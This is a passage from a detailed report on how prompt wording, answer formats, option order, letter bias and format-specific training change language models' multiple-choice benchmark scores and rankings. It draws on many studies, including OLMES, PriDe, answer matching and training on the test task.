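One of their questions asks which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched the model's choice from dogs to chickens. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", which represents the main meaning of the question, went from 0.52 to −0.06. The researchers measure each change by dividing the difference between the two values by the average of their absolute values, which gives about 0.03 for the first pair and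 2, the maximum, for the second. Averaged over many questions, this measure ranged from 1.27 to 1.75 across the 50 models, so even the most stable model changed a great deal internally.

Sensitivity was lower in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, and lower in larger models of the same series. It was higher in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Solved examples reduced sensitivity, and for most models the first example helped the most. Sclar and colleagues had found that size, instruction tuning and solved examples don't eliminate sensitivity, which is compatible with the reductions found by Qin and colleagues. Their measure correlates with how often a model's answers stay the same, but it can't be converted into points of accuracy. In their data, most of the word effects were unstable even when the answer did not change.

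Changes to the prompt also affect newer models. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) reports that random changes lowered the accuracy of GPT-5-nano by 6.87%, compared with 35.68% for Google's much older Gemma 2 2B. Because random changes can damage a question's content as well as its form, these figures are better for comparing the two models than for measuring the effect of format.

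## Experiments that change how the answer is given

The experiments described so far mostly changed the text around a question. Researchers can also change how the model answers, by having it pick a letter, assign a probability to each option's text, or write an answer without seeing any options. These changes often move scores more than rewording does, partly because each way of answering requires a different skill.

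### Letters or the options' text

Lee and colleagues tested 22 open models, with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters, on eight benchmarks in both the lettered and the cloze format. Their prompts contained no solved examples, and they scored the cloze format per token. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | What the items ask | Lettered | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 89.1 | 62.6 |
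| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| OpenBookQA | Science facts applied to a situation | 73.5 | 43.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| HellaSwag | How a text continues | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA | How to achieve an everyday goal | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| WinoGrande | Which name fills a gap | 58.1 | 65.6 |

Models score higher on the first five benchmarks when they answer with a letter, and higher on the other three with cloze scoring. On HellaSwag, letter answers score 34.4%, only 9 points above chance, although the same models choose the ending labeled correct for most questions when the evaluator compares the endings' probabilities.

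Lee and colleagues' explanation is that exam questions often require comparing the options, which the cloze prompt doesn't show, while a HellaSwag ending just continues a text.

The prompts may also have contributed. In the lettered version of HellaSwag, the model reads the context, four labelled endings and the word "Completion:". The prompt includes no instruction to answer with a letter, so a model could reasonably start writing out an ending. A single solved example makes the task clear, and it raised the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B from 44.9% to 73.5%, close to its cloze score of 77.3%. On PIQA, with one example, the same model scored higher with letters than with cloze (83.4% against 79.9%). The base version also improved on lettered HellaSwag, but only to 50.9%. Most of the instruction-tuned model's gap therefore came from not being told how to answer. The base model seems to have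 more trouble with the format itself.

Solved examples can also lower scores. With no examples, Llama 3.2 1B scored 67.4% on ARC-Easy when answering with letters and 55.0% in the cloze format. With ten examples, its letter score fell to 37.9% and its cloze score rose to 70.0%, so which format gave this model the higher score depended on the number of examples.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the grammar of an item predicts the better format. They labelled 200 training items from each benchmark by hand, choosing cloze where an option would complete the question as a coherent sentence and letters where the reader has to compare options. They then trained a classifier on these labels and used it to choose a format for every test item. Compared with using the better single format throughout, average scores fell by 8 points on MMLU and 17 on OpenBookQA, and no benchmark gained more than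 a tenth of a point. An item that reads like an unfinished sentence can therefore still suit letters better, so the type of task does not fully explain which format works better.

The higher cloze score on HellaSwag is not necessarily a better measure of common sense. When Chizhov and colleagues hid the context, OLMo 2 32B scored higher in the cloze format than with a numbered list, so some of the cloze advantage may come from cues in the endings.

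### A format chooser that may have seen the key

A second classifier in the same paper appeared to do much better. Lee and colleagues trained it on the models' own results to learn which format worked better for each model on each item. When it chose the format, average scores were 5.7 points higher on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA than with the better single format. They conclude that testing every item in one fixed format often underestimates a model.

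But the paper lists "the index of the answer" among the classifier's inputs and does not say that the researchers withheld it at test time. A classifier that receives the key can raise scores without knowing anything about formats. On PIQA, Llama 3.2 1B scored 49.1% with letters, which is what it would get by always choosing the same letter. Suppose it did, and a selector used the lettered format whenever that letter was correct and the cloze format otherwise. If cloze accuracy on those remaining items were the usual 76.7%, the total would be

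49.1 + 0.509 × 76.7 = 88.1

The reported score is 88.4%. The same calculation gives 72.1% for HellaSwag, where the paper reports 71.8%, and 79.3% for WinoGrande, where it reports 76.4%.

Without the key, it is hard to see how mixing in a format that scores at chance could raise this model's HellaSwag score by 9 points. The sentence about inputs may describe only the training stage, so this isn't proof of a leak. Still, the gains aren't good evidence of hidden ability until someone reproduces them with the key removed. The problem doesn't affect the comparison of the 22 models, which didn't use the classifier.

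### Reporting the better of two formats

For their OLMES standard, Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models in two formats, with five solved examples in each prompt. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the answers and the model gives the letter of one. In the cloze format, the prompt doesn't list the answers, and the model's choice is the one whose text it rates most probable. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models scored close to chance with letters but above chance in the cloze format. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% in the cloze format, where its error rate was nearly five times as high.

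The strongest models also did better on PIQA when they answered with letters, and about equally well in both formats on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and BoolQ. The lettered HellaSwag prompt in these tests includes the instruction "Choose the best continuation:", which Lee and colleagues' prompt does not. The large cloze advantage in the earlier table therefore reflects zero-shot testing of small and medium-sized models more than HellaSwag itself.

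OLMES tests every model on every task in both multiple-choice and cloze formats and reports the higher score. This avoids underrating weak models that can't yet answer by letter and strong models that score lower in the cloze format.

Using one fixed cloze scoring rule per task lowers scores very little. On average, the chosen rule scored within 1.1 points of each model's best rule, and within 0.6 points on every task except BoolQ. PMI needs a second pass through the model, so Gu and colleagues used it only for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. On MMLU they chose the per-character rule, although PMI was best for 8 of the 15 models.

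Taking the higher of two scores introduces a small upward bias. Each score contains some luck, and the rule tends to pick the luckier one. If a model is equally good in both formats and the two scores have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the higher one exceeds the true accuracy by an average of

σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ

OpenBookQA has 500 items, so σ is about 2.2 points for a model scoring near 50%, and the bias is about 1.3 points. The bias is smaller in practice because both formats use the same items, and it vanishes when one format scores far higher than the other, as for Llama 3 70B on ARC-Challenge. The rule therefore slightly raises the scores of models that do about equally well in both formats.

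Reporting the higher of the two formats' scores also inflates the results of models that can't do the task in either format. Pythia 1B, one of the weakest models, has a published BoolQ score of 56.8%, which comes from the lettered format. Always answering "yes" would score about 62%, so the published figure is the higher of two scores that show no ability. An evaluator could remove this bias by using half of the items to choose the format and reporting the score on the other half.

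The rule also puts scores from different formats in the same column. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 7B scores 54.2% in the cloze format, and Llama 2 13B scores 67.3% when answering with letters. OLMES reports the higher of each model's two scores, so the 7B model can't score above 54.2% with letters, and the 13B model leads by at least 13 points in that format. The lead could be much smaller in the cloze format.

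Within the chosen format, OLMES scores are fairly stable. Gu and colleagues changed the punctuation, the word "Answer" and three of the five solved examples, separately and together, for five models and three tasks. The average over the four versions was never more than 1.4 points from the standard score. The changes were mild, so this result doesn't contradict the large spreads that Sclar and colleagues found with hundreds of layouts.

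### A preference for certain letters

The lettered format has its own problem, because models choose some letters more often than others. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence of this from 20 models and three benchmarks. On 1,000 MMLU items with equal numbers of correct answers at A, B, C and D, Meta's LLaMA 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 chose C most often, at 32.3%.

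They also moved the correct answer to the same position in every MMLU item.

| Model | Original positions | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

When every correct answer is moved to A, LLaMA 30B beats GPT-3.5, although it trails by 14 points on the original test. No serious benchmark puts all its correct answers at A, however. Averaged over the four versions of the test, with the correct answers all at A, B, C or D, LLaMA 30B scores 53.4%, almost the same as its original score, and GPT-3.5 scores 67.2%, the same as its original score. When correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, most of the effect of a model's preference for certain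 letters cancels out in the total score. The preference matters more on a small or unbalanced test, and to anyone who reads individual answers.

Option A is always the first option, so a model that prefers it could be favoring the letter or the position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer and measured the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the groups. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, this was 5.5 points. It was 5.1 when the labels were shuffled, so that the first option might be called C, and 1.0 when the labels were removed and the model wrote out its chosen option. This suggests that the letters are the main cause of GPT-3.5's uneven accuracy.

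The result was similar for most models, but Llama 2 13B and 70B became slightly more uneven on MMLU and ARC without labels. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) consider the shuffling test inconclusive because its effect on the imbalance varied widely between models. Position probably has an effect too, but one that varies by model.

Removing the option labels lowered GPT-3.5's MMLU accuracy only slightly, from 67.2% to 66.7%. Most of the open models lost accuracy without labels, because the researchers then had to compare the probabilities of the options' texts. Warning GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order, or asking it to reason step by step, did little to reduce the imbalance.

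Zheng and colleagues propose PriDe, a correction that doesn't require the answer key. It treats the probability a model gives a letter as the product of two factors: the model's bias toward that letter, and the probability it would give the option next to the letter without that bias. To estimate the bias, the evaluator takes a small share of the items, such as 5%, and rotates the options so that each one appears next to every letter. Averaging over the rotations cancels the effect of the options' content and leaves only the bias. The evaluator then divides the letter probabilities on all the other items by this estimate.

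Suppose a model's bias toward the labels A to D gives them weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Without this bias, it would assign a probability of 0.4 to "iron", which is option D, and 0.2 to each of the other options. Multiplying the weights by these probabilities gives scores of 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.04, so the model answers A. Dividing the scores by the label weights restores 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and the answer becomes D. This correction can go wrong if the model's label bias changes from one question to the next.

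### What a 75-point gap from reordering means

*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) reports the largest effects of option order. The gap between the best and worst orders was about 13 to 75 points for GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT.

These numbers are easy to misread because the researchers chose the order of the answer options separately for each item, knowing the correct answer. In effect, the upper score counts an item as right if the model answers correctly in at least one order, and the lower score only if it does so in every order. GPT-4 scored 84.3% on CommonsenseQA in the original order, with a lower score of 71.7% and an upper score of 94.6%. The order therefore determines whether GPT-4 answers correctly on about 23% of the items.

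Shuffling a whole test has a much smaller effect, because it helps on some of these items and hurts on others. If GPT-4 had an even chance of getting each of these items right, its score on 1,000 items would typically change by less than a point. The gaps do show that many individual answers depend on the order of the options. On MMLU's abstract algebra questions, GPT-4's limits were 27% and 80%, so the order determined whether it got more than half of them right.

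Some of the fragile items are ambiguous. One CommonsenseQA question asks what most items in retail stores are, even when they are on sale, and the options include "overpriced" and "expensive". A person might also hesitate between those. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka prompted the models to judge whether such questions could have more than one highly probable answer, and the models answered yes in over 94% of cases. The paper gives no rate for the other items, though, so the result could also come from models that answer yes to almost any question.

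### Which models change places

A format change alters a leaderboard's ranking only if it affects some models more than others. Alzahrani and colleagues tested 11 open models on MMLU and found that rankings shifted by up to eight places when they replaced the answer labels A to D with rare symbols, put every correct answer at B, or used the cloze format. Yi 6B dropped from third to seventh or eighth place with rare symbols or cloze scoring. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B never moved by more than two places.

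The researchers suspect that models such as Yi 6B have adapted to the style of the benchmark, but they couldn't check this because the developers haven't published the training data. Normal tests also don't use rare symbols as answer labels, so a model that handles A to D well but not a Cyrillic letter has no disadvantage on them. The switch to cloze scoring is a more realistic concern, because published scores use both formats.

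There is less evidence on ordinary shuffling. Options such as "both A and B" stop making sense after a shuffle, so Alzahrani and colleagues used three subjects that they had checked and corrected by hand, about 300 items in total. Yi 6B fell from 41.3% to 33.0% and from third to ninth place, while the two best models kept their positions. About 78% of model pairs stayed in the same order. On so few items, a shuffle can easily move a score by 2 points just by changing which guesses happen to be right. That is enough to reorder the middle of this table, but Yi 6B's 8-point drop is harder to explain that way.

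Gu and colleagues considered running every item with its options rotated through all the positions, but decided the gain wasn't worth the computing time. They note that a model with an extreme preference for one letter would score near chance when answering with letters, so OLMES would report its cloze score instead. That protects only against extreme cases, since a milder preference can lower a model's lettered score and still leave it above the cloze score.

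### More options

MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question where MMLU has four, which lowers the chance level from 25% to as low as 10%. A model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest would score 70% with four options and 64% with ten, even though its ability in the subject is the same. A larger drop would require harder questions or new options that the model is likely to mistake for the right answer.

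An experiment by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggests that removing the options a model ranks lowest has little effect on its score. They had models rank the answer options, then kept only the top two. GPT-4's score fell from 84.3% to 84.2% on CommonsenseQA and from 66.1% to 65.3% on MMLU's professional law questions. InstructGPT's score on high school chemistry fell further, from 44.8% to 37.9%, perhaps because its top two left out some correct answers.

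Extra options can also provide more clues to the right answer. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra options in MMLU-Pro. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to find the right answer from the options alone, and it scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro. Corrected for chance, those scores are 19% and 34%, so the longer lists contain more usable cues. Without this training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro, so a model tested in the normal way may use few of these cues.

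### When the tokenizer swallows the letter

Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, studied questions about images, where the model also picks a labelled option. They tested seven models on five datasets in 48 formats, which combined four kinds of label (capitals, small letters, numbers and Roman numerals), four kinds of punctuation around the label and three ways of separating the options. They rotated the options in every format, so option order can't explain the differences between formats.

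On one dataset, LLaVA-OV ranked second-last in one of these formats and first in another, with a difference of nearly 50 points. The researchers trace much of this to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the prompt never contains the token "A", which the model is supposed to answer with. The model then needs to have learned separately that "(A" and "A" refer to the same option.

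| Model | Average change in accuracy when the bare label is missing |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | −43.4 |
| LLaVA-OV | −30.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | −18.3 |
| Phi-3.5 | −5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | +0.9 |
| Phi-4 | +4.2 |

The seventh model, Google's Gemma 3, has a tokenizer that always keeps the label separate from the brackets, and its accuracy varied least. This supports the explanation that merging them into one token lowers accuracy, because Gemma was given the same brackets as the other models. But Qwen2.5-VL's tokenizer merges them and its accuracy doesn't drop, so merging isn't enough to cause the problem. Two widely used image benchmarks, MMMU and MMMU-Pro, write their labels as "(A)", so a model with this problem would score too low on them.

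Familiarity with the labels doesn't fully explain the remaining differences. Two models did better with the names of Greek letters as labels than with ordinary numbers, although exam questions rarely use Greek letter names.

Newer and larger models' scores still varied with the format, but less. On one dataset, GPT-5.2 mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% and GPT-5.2 nano between 57.2% and 61.4%, with mini ahead in all 48 formats. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL beat the 32-billion-parameter version in 7 of the 48. Changing the format can reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores, but here it didn't come close to reversing the 10-point gap between mini and nano.

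### Writing the answer without options

All these problems disappear if the model writes its own answer without seeing a list of options, but the answer then has to be graded. Chandak and colleagues use a second language model, which receives the question, the reference answer and the written answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. They call this answer matching.

They tested it first on hard questions from MATH, a set of competition problems whose written answers a program can check reliably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions in several ways. The table shows how closely each way of scoring agrees with the program's grading of the model's written answers, measured by Scott's π, which is similar to kappa and is 0 at chance level.

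| How the answer was scored | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Cloze format | 0.07 |
| Choice from a list of options | 0.26 |
| Each option judged true or false on its own | 0.43 |
| Written answer, graded by DeepSeek V3 without the key | 0.72 |
| Written answer, matched to the key by a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.97 |
| Written answer, matched to the key by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |

In 85% of the cases where the multiple-choice result disagreed with the program, the model had picked the right option but hadn't produced the right answer by itself. Averages can also mislead. The true-or-false method gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often marked different questions as correct.

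I think this table makes the formats with options look somewhat worse than they are. The last three rows grade the same written answers that the program checked. The first three rely on new answers from the model, and a model doesn't always answer the same question the same way. Hua and colleagues found that Gemma's written answers to MATH questions got the same grade under all 12 templates only 68% of the time. A fair comparison would include a second set of written answers from Qwen, whose agreement with the first set would also be below 1. But this variation can't explain why so many of the disagreements go in the same direction.

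People graded 800 ordinary-language responses each for MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Recent models that compared responses with the answer key agreed with the human graders about as well as two humans agreed with each other. Models that graded without the key did much worse, and more than 80% of the errors made by DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini came from accepting wrong answers.

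Scores fell when models had to answer without seeing the options. On GPQA Diamond they fell by more than 20 points, and the best model scored 60%. Lucky guesses on the multiple-choice version explain part of the drop. A score of 80% on a four-option test is about 73% after correcting for chance, so if a model fell from 80% to 60%, guessing would explain about a third of the drop.

The rankings changed too. Small commercial chat models such as GPT-4o mini moved up, while some open models, including Gemma 3 27B on MMLU-Pro, fell considerably. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the companies had optimized the commercial models for conversation. Three different matching models produced nearly the same ranking, so the choice of matching model probably didn't cause the changes.

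Many multiple-choice questions can't be used without their options, because they depend on the list or have several good answers. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough and had a single correct answer. This removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share from science and engineering, so the new ranking applies to a narrower set of subjects than MMLU-Pro.

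### Calculating instead of choosing

Calculation problems avoid most of the difficulty of grading open-ended answers, because a program can compare the model's number with the correct one. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 670 atmospheric science problems from an existing multiple-choice benchmark. In one version the model chose among four options, and in the other it had to write a program that computed the answer.

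| Model | Chose an option | Corrected for chance | Computed within 5% | Computed within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5 | 92.7 | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 73.5 | 49.6 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 flash | 88.1 | 84.1 | 43.3 | 45.8 |

The paper reports an effect of 12 to 39 points, but this range combines two analyses. Across all the problems, the chance-corrected multiple-choice score was 20 to 39 points higher than the computed score, even when computed answers were allowed to be off by 20%. The researchers then found faulty answer keys in 19 of the 67 templates used to generate the problems. Excluding those templates reduced the difference to 12 to 27 points, which is the better estimate.

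Faulty answer keys widen the gap between the computed and multiple-choice scores. When the key is wrong, a model that computes the correct value gets no credit for its program, but in the multiple-choice version it may still pick the key as the closest option. Removing the faulty templates raised the computed scores by 6 to 18 points and the multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6.

Ran and colleagues also read the responses and found that, on problems where a model's program gave a badly wrong number, the model often reached the same number in the multiple-choice version and then chose the nearest option. Sometimes the response included a remark that the result wasn't on the list. The usual correction for guessing doesn't remove this advantage, because choosing the nearest value works better than choosing at random.

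The second version removes the answer options and also requires programming, so either change could affect the scores. On the researchers' own set of problems, strong models' scores differed by only around 3 points between writing a program and working the answer out in text. The programming requirement therefore explains little of the gap for these models, but it may explain more for the weaker models in the study.

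### Why evaluators keep the options

Across 17 models, Chandak and colleagues found that having models write free responses and matching these to a reference answer cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they saw options. The models usually solved the question first, and if their result wasn't among the options, they tried again or went through the options one at a time.

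That comparison only applies to models that reason in writing. A base model can answer a question with lettered options in one pass without writing anything, which takes far less computation. Gu and colleagues add that small base models, and models early in training, do so badly on tasks with written answers that it is hard to tell from the scores which one is better. Researchers who want to compare such models therefore almost have to provide answer options.

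Multiple-choice options also make grading exact. Anyone who compares the letters again gets the same result, except in rare near-ties that different hardware can flip. A grading model can make mistakes, and a company can withdraw it. Chandak and colleagues avoid the second problem by using open models, which anyone can keep. They didn't test how the grader handles answers designed to fool it, such as vague answers or several answers at once. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only when another model grades it.

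For many of the tasks in this report, removing the options isn't possible or would change little. BoolQ and RTE have only two permitted answers, so writing "yes" is much the same task as picking it. In HellaSwag, the model picks the best of four endings. Without those options, it could write many sensible endings to the example of the woman with the bucket, and answer matching would mark nearly all of them wrong.

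### Safety questions in both formats

Removing the answer options usually lowers a model's score on knowledge questions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found that removing them raised scores on some safety questions. Five models answered 220 questions both with and without options.

| Benchmark | What a good score means | With options | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The model doesn't just agree with the user | 33.7 | 53.3 |
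| BBQ | No social bias in answers about people | 94.3 | 99.2 |
| TruthfulQA | No common misconceptions | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| AI factual recall | Correct facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| MMLU | Correct exam answers | 85.4 | 76.2 |

These differences can't be attributed to the format alone. The scoring also changed, since a program read the chosen letters while a language model judged the written answers by different rules for each benchmark. On the BBQ questions where the passage does give the answer, scores rose from 91.1% to 99.3%, but a judge checking for bias may pass a cautious answer that avoids the question, which would be marked wrong in the multiple-choice version. On MMLU, a few questions referred to options that were no longer there. Without those questions, the drop shrank from 8.8 to 6.0 points in the runs that used a single call to the model.

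The effect on sycophancy scores varied greatly between models. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% with answer options and 60.0% without, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 42.1% to 75.0%. GPT-5.2 led by 15 points with options but trailed by 15 without them. There were only 70 sycophancy questions, so the sizes of these leads are uncertain, but a company looking for the less sycophantic model would choose differently depending on the format.

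A question's format can also change when the model is part of a larger system. Gringras tested a setup that splits a question into subtasks, sends them to separate model calls and combines the results. Across four safety benchmarks, this lowered the average score by 7.3 points compared with asking the model directly. The subtask calls almost never received the answer options, although the final call still had to choose one.

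To measure the effect of the missing options, Gringras added them to every call for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 through the original setup, and 186 with the options restored. Three other models recovered between 40% and 66% of what they had lost. Llama 4 recovered nothing, so the missing options probably did not cause its lower score.

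## Experiments that train models on the task format

A model may have learned an answer but still choose the wrong letter on a multiple-choice test, so part of its score may reflect training on similar questions. The size of that part is hard to determine from a finished model because developers rarely publish all their training data. Some researchers have therefore trained models on chosen tasks or formats, or tested a model at several points during its training, to see how such training changes the scores.

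### Practice on other tasks

Webson and colleagues built T0 to find out whether training on some tasks helps a model with others. They sorted 62 English datasets into 12 tasks and kept four out of training: textual inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing how a text ends, and telling word senses apart. These four tasks include RTE, WSC, HellaSwag and WiC, respectively.

T0 started as a version of Google's T5 with 11 billion parameters and was then trained on the task format. It did better than the original T5 on all the held-out datasets under the same prompts, so the added training clearly helped. Its median score also equalled or beat GPT-3's score on 9 of the 11 held-out datasets, all but HellaSwag and WinoGrande, although GPT-3 is about 16 times as large. The comparison with T5 is better evidence that the training helped, because T0 and GPT-3 differ in many other ways.

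Training on more varied prompts also helped. When the researchers increased the number of prompts per training dataset from one to an average of 5.7, the median score rose on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets and the interquartile range narrowed on 7. Adding the prompts that pose a different task from the dataset's original one raised the median on 9 datasets and narrowed the range on 8.

Adding more training datasets raised T0's median scores but didn't reliably make it less sensitive to prompt wording. On ANLI, for example, some prompts always did badly, so the range of scores widened as the others improved.

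In FLAN, a similar Google project from the same year, this kind of training lowered the scores of a model with 8 billion parameters on held-out tasks, and extra prompts made almost no difference. Webson and colleagues saw gains even with 3 billion parameters. They suggest that the results differed because their prompts were more diverse and T5's original training suited the method better, but they didn't test either explanation.

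### What counts as a new task

T0's result is more impressive the more the held-out tasks differed from the tasks it was trained on. Webson and colleagues admit that task categories are fuzzy, so they grouped datasets mostly by format rather than by the skill required. The "commonsense" label, for example, covers datasets ranging from school science to American customs.

By that rule, HellaSwag is new to T0 because the model was never trained to choose an ending. It is less new if tasks are grouped by skill, since T0 was trained on multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. RTE has a similar problem because T0 was trained to judge whether two Quora questions are duplicates, and two sentences that mean the same thing also imply each other. The researchers held out sentence completion partly because it might be too similar to inference, and duplicate detection might be too similar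 as well. T0's results are therefore good evidence that training carries over to related tasks, but weaker evidence that it carries over to unrelated ones.

GPT-3's training data also included practice material for question answering, such as web pages that list trivia questions with their answers. Webson and colleagues suspect that such pages explain much of what models can do without further training.

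A later version, T0++, was also trained on six of the eight SuperGLUE tasks, all except RTE and CommitmentBank. Its SuperGLUE average would therefore mix tasks it was trained on with tasks that were new to it, so comparing that average with GPT-3's would be misleading.

### Learning to answer with a letter

Gu and colleagues tested the April 2024 version of OLMo 7B on MMLU at several points in its training, using a lettered format and a cloze format. Its lettered score stayed at chance until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, by which point its cloze score was already above chance. Later the lettered score overtook the cloze score, which levelled off.

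The cloze scores show that the model was learning the material in the 57 subjects before it could use the letters. Testing only with letters would have made this knowledge seem to appear suddenly. A sudden rise on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in the ability the benchmark is named after, unless the score also jumps in other formats. This is one training run, so the 400 billion figure shouldn't be taken as a general threshold.

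*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports a similar sequence for simple facts. The model it studies could complete sentences and fill in blanks after 70,000 training steps, answer open questions after 85,000, and answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000. It could answer negated multiple-choice questions only after 868,000 steps, and could verify statements only even later in training.

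But learning a format didn't give the model access to everything it knew. The paper also checks whether a fact the model could retrieve in one format was available in another by the expected step. It was in 72.3% of cases for multiple choice, but only 31.9% for sentence completion. So a model can score low in a format it has learned because it can't retrieve some of what it knows in that format.

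A model that can already link answer options to their letters may need very little help with the lettered format. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) treats this linking as a separate ability and tests Codex, an OpenAI model that is good at it. On the first part of ANLI, which has three possible answers, Codex scored 33.2% with letters and no solved examples, which is chance level. With one example, it scored 61.7%. Its cloze score fell from 45.3% to 35.6% when the example was added, even though the researchers used whichever cloze scoring rule did best on the test set.

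Developers also train models on the format deliberately. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a report on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, attributes small models' poor scores on questions answered by letter mainly to the format. For the last stage of training, the model's developers had a larger model write four multiple-choice questions for each of a set of educational web pages. They also observe that instruction tuning greatly improves these scores for some small models, such as Llama 3.2 1B, but hardly changes them for models already trained on more than 10 trillion tokens.

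### Giving every model the same practice

If developers give their models different amounts of practice on a benchmark's type of task, the ranking may partly reflect that practice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested this on 56 open base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before November 2023 with later ones because around then developers began to report adding instruction data to pretraining or choosing training data by its effect on benchmark scores.

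Newer models also tend to use more computing power, so the researchers fitted this formula to the scores:

accuracy = *r* + α · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ · *N*

Here *r* is the chance level and *C* is the training compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Accuracy stays at chance until log *C* reaches *c*, then rises at rate α. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test.

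They then trained all the models on the same data before testing them again, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap between the two groups disappeared.

| Benchmark | Format | Gap before practice (points) | Gap after practice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
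| MMLU | Lettered | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | Cloze | 0.8 | Not reported |
| ARC-Challenge | Lettered | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Cloze | 0.1 | Not reported |
| HellaSwag | Lettered | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | Cloze | 1.2 | Not reported |
| GSM8K | Written answer | 19.1 | 0.5 |

The table gives the size of each gap, regardless of which group is ahead. None of the cloze gaps or the gaps after practice is statistically significant.

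For MMLU, the cloze results are good evidence that the 100,000 questions taught the older models the format more than facts. Without the extra training, older models did about as well as newer ones when they didn't have to answer with letters, so they probably knew about as much. Solved examples in the prompt didn't close the gap between older and newer models, even with ten examples for HellaSwag and 25 for ARC.

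Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the gap using only older models. They trained a copy of each model on the practice questions and compared it with the original. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, leads similar to those of the newer models. When the researchers then trained both groups further on practice questions, the difference disappeared again.

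Gu and colleagues tested two versions of OLMo 7B on MMLU. The April 2024 version, whose pretraining included instruction data, was trained on 2 trillion tokens and scored 54.4% when answering with letters. The earlier version was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens but did better in the cloze format, at 40.5%, than with letters. Training on more text evidently wasn't enough to teach it the lettered format, although the two versions may differ in other ways too.

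The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 mathematics problems likely teaches a model mathematics as well as the test format. The estimate is also imprecise. In a second analysis, the newer models' remaining lead on GSM8K was zero with a standard error of 3.2 points, so a real lead of up to about 6 points is compatible with the data.

On some harder benchmarks, practice reduced the gap but did not close it. The gap fell from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest MATH problems. Most of the practice questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro has up to ten, so the models had little practice with the letters after D. When the researchers cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the gap after practice was 1.6 points and no longer significant.

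### Seen items, practised tasks and learned formats

A model may have been trained on HellaSwag's test items themselves (contamination), on other HellaSwag items, or on questions about any subject that have lettered answer choices. A model that has only memorized test items should do no better on new ones. Training on other HellaSwag items should help with new ones, but may also teach the model cues in the endings that don't exist elsewhere. Training on lettered questions should raise lettered scores on many benchmarks and do little for cloze scores.

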